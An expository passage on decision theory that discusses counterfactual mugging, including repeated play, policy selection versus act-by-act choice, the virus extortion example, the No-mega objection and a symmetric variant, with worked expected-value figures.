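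One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* remarked that paying is much less strange if the game repeats. This is clearly true if the predictor relies on the player's record. Suppose it expects the player to do what they did the last time the coin landed heads, and reads that choice correctly 95% of the time. Paying $100 now raises the chance of receiving $10,000 on each tails from 5% to 95%. On average, one toss lands tails before the next heads, so paying adds $9,000 to the player's expected winnings before they are asked again, and CDT recommends it. A learner that remembers its last choice and counts future rewards could also discover that paying is worthwhile. If the predictor reads the player's current policy each time, repetition doesn't change what CDT recommends.

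### Comparing whole policies

As in the closed-box game, the remedy is for the learner to keep an average for each policy instead of each act. Here the average must also include the rounds in which the learner makes no choice.

Soares and Fallenstein recommend the same change for an agent that already knows the rules of the game. Under their approach, called policy selection, the agent ranks complete rules for responding to observations, picks the best, and only then looks up the response that rule gives for the observation it has made. This agent can still choose the rule that conditions on what it sees whenever that rule is best, but an agent that always conditions first can't always imitate the best rule.

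CDT also needs this change, even though it recommends against paying in response to the termite letter. In another of their examples, a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost both the researcher and an agent at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only if the agent seems almost certain to pay. CDT recommends paying once the virus is out, so the researcher releases it. A policy of refusing would have prevented the threat. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) likewise argues that both EDT and CDT face counterexamples, and offers functional decision theory as a solution to both sets.

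Finding the best policy by trial can be slow. In the coin-toss game, the difference of $4,450 a round shows up within a dozen or so rounds of each policy. In the termite game, the difference is only $941 a round, and rare infestations give the loss in a single round a standard deviation of about $100,000. A learner that looked only at total losses would need roughly 90,000 rounds of each policy before the difference was twice its standard error. It could learn much faster by recording infestations and payments separately, since the number of infestations doesn't depend on the policy, but then it would be using a hypothesis about how the game works, as the infra-Bayesian player does.

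### Should someone who sees heads pay?

The case for refusing to pay is strongest in Nesov's original version, where the player will never meet the predictor again. The coin has already landed, and the player could have received the $10,000 only if it had landed the other way. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so a player who believes in many parallel worlds can't assume that it landed differently in some of them. Paying is a pure loss to everyone the player has reason to care about, unless the player cares about someone who might have existed.

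Defenders of paying reply that, before the toss, anyone would have wanted to be someone who pays. A refuser can agree and still deny that this gives them a reason to pay now, just as a two-boxer can agree that it is better to be disposed to one-box without accepting that as a reason to one-box.

The argument from the earlier point of view also requires a probability for everything that might have happened. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* invented a rival predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay. If a player has a probability n of meeting No-mega and otherwise plays the ordinary game with a perfect predictor, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − n) and refusing is worth $10,000 × n, so refusing is better when n is above about a third. A player who has just met the original predictor can't dismiss No-mega merely as a fantasy, because the original predictor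 was also a fantasy before they met. Other readers replied that a player has no particular reason to expect No-mega rather than an opposite figure who rewards payers, so the two possibilities cancel out.

A symmetric version of the game makes refusing harder to defend. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100 and then gives the player $10,000 if it expects they would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Against a perfect predictor, someone who would pay either way gains $9,900 for certain, while someone who would refuse either way gets nothing. But this doesn't settle whether to pay in the original game, because there the player who pays $100 never receives the $10,000.

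Repetition weakens the refuser's position in a similar way. Over 100 rounds with a 95% accurate predictor, a habitual payer can expect $470,000 and a habitual refuser $25,000. The refuser can no longer say that the $10,000 belongs to someone who never existed, since about half of the tosses land tails for the same person. The refuser is left with the two-boxer's defence, that the predictor had already decided what to give on tails and that each payment, taken alone, would still have wasted $100.
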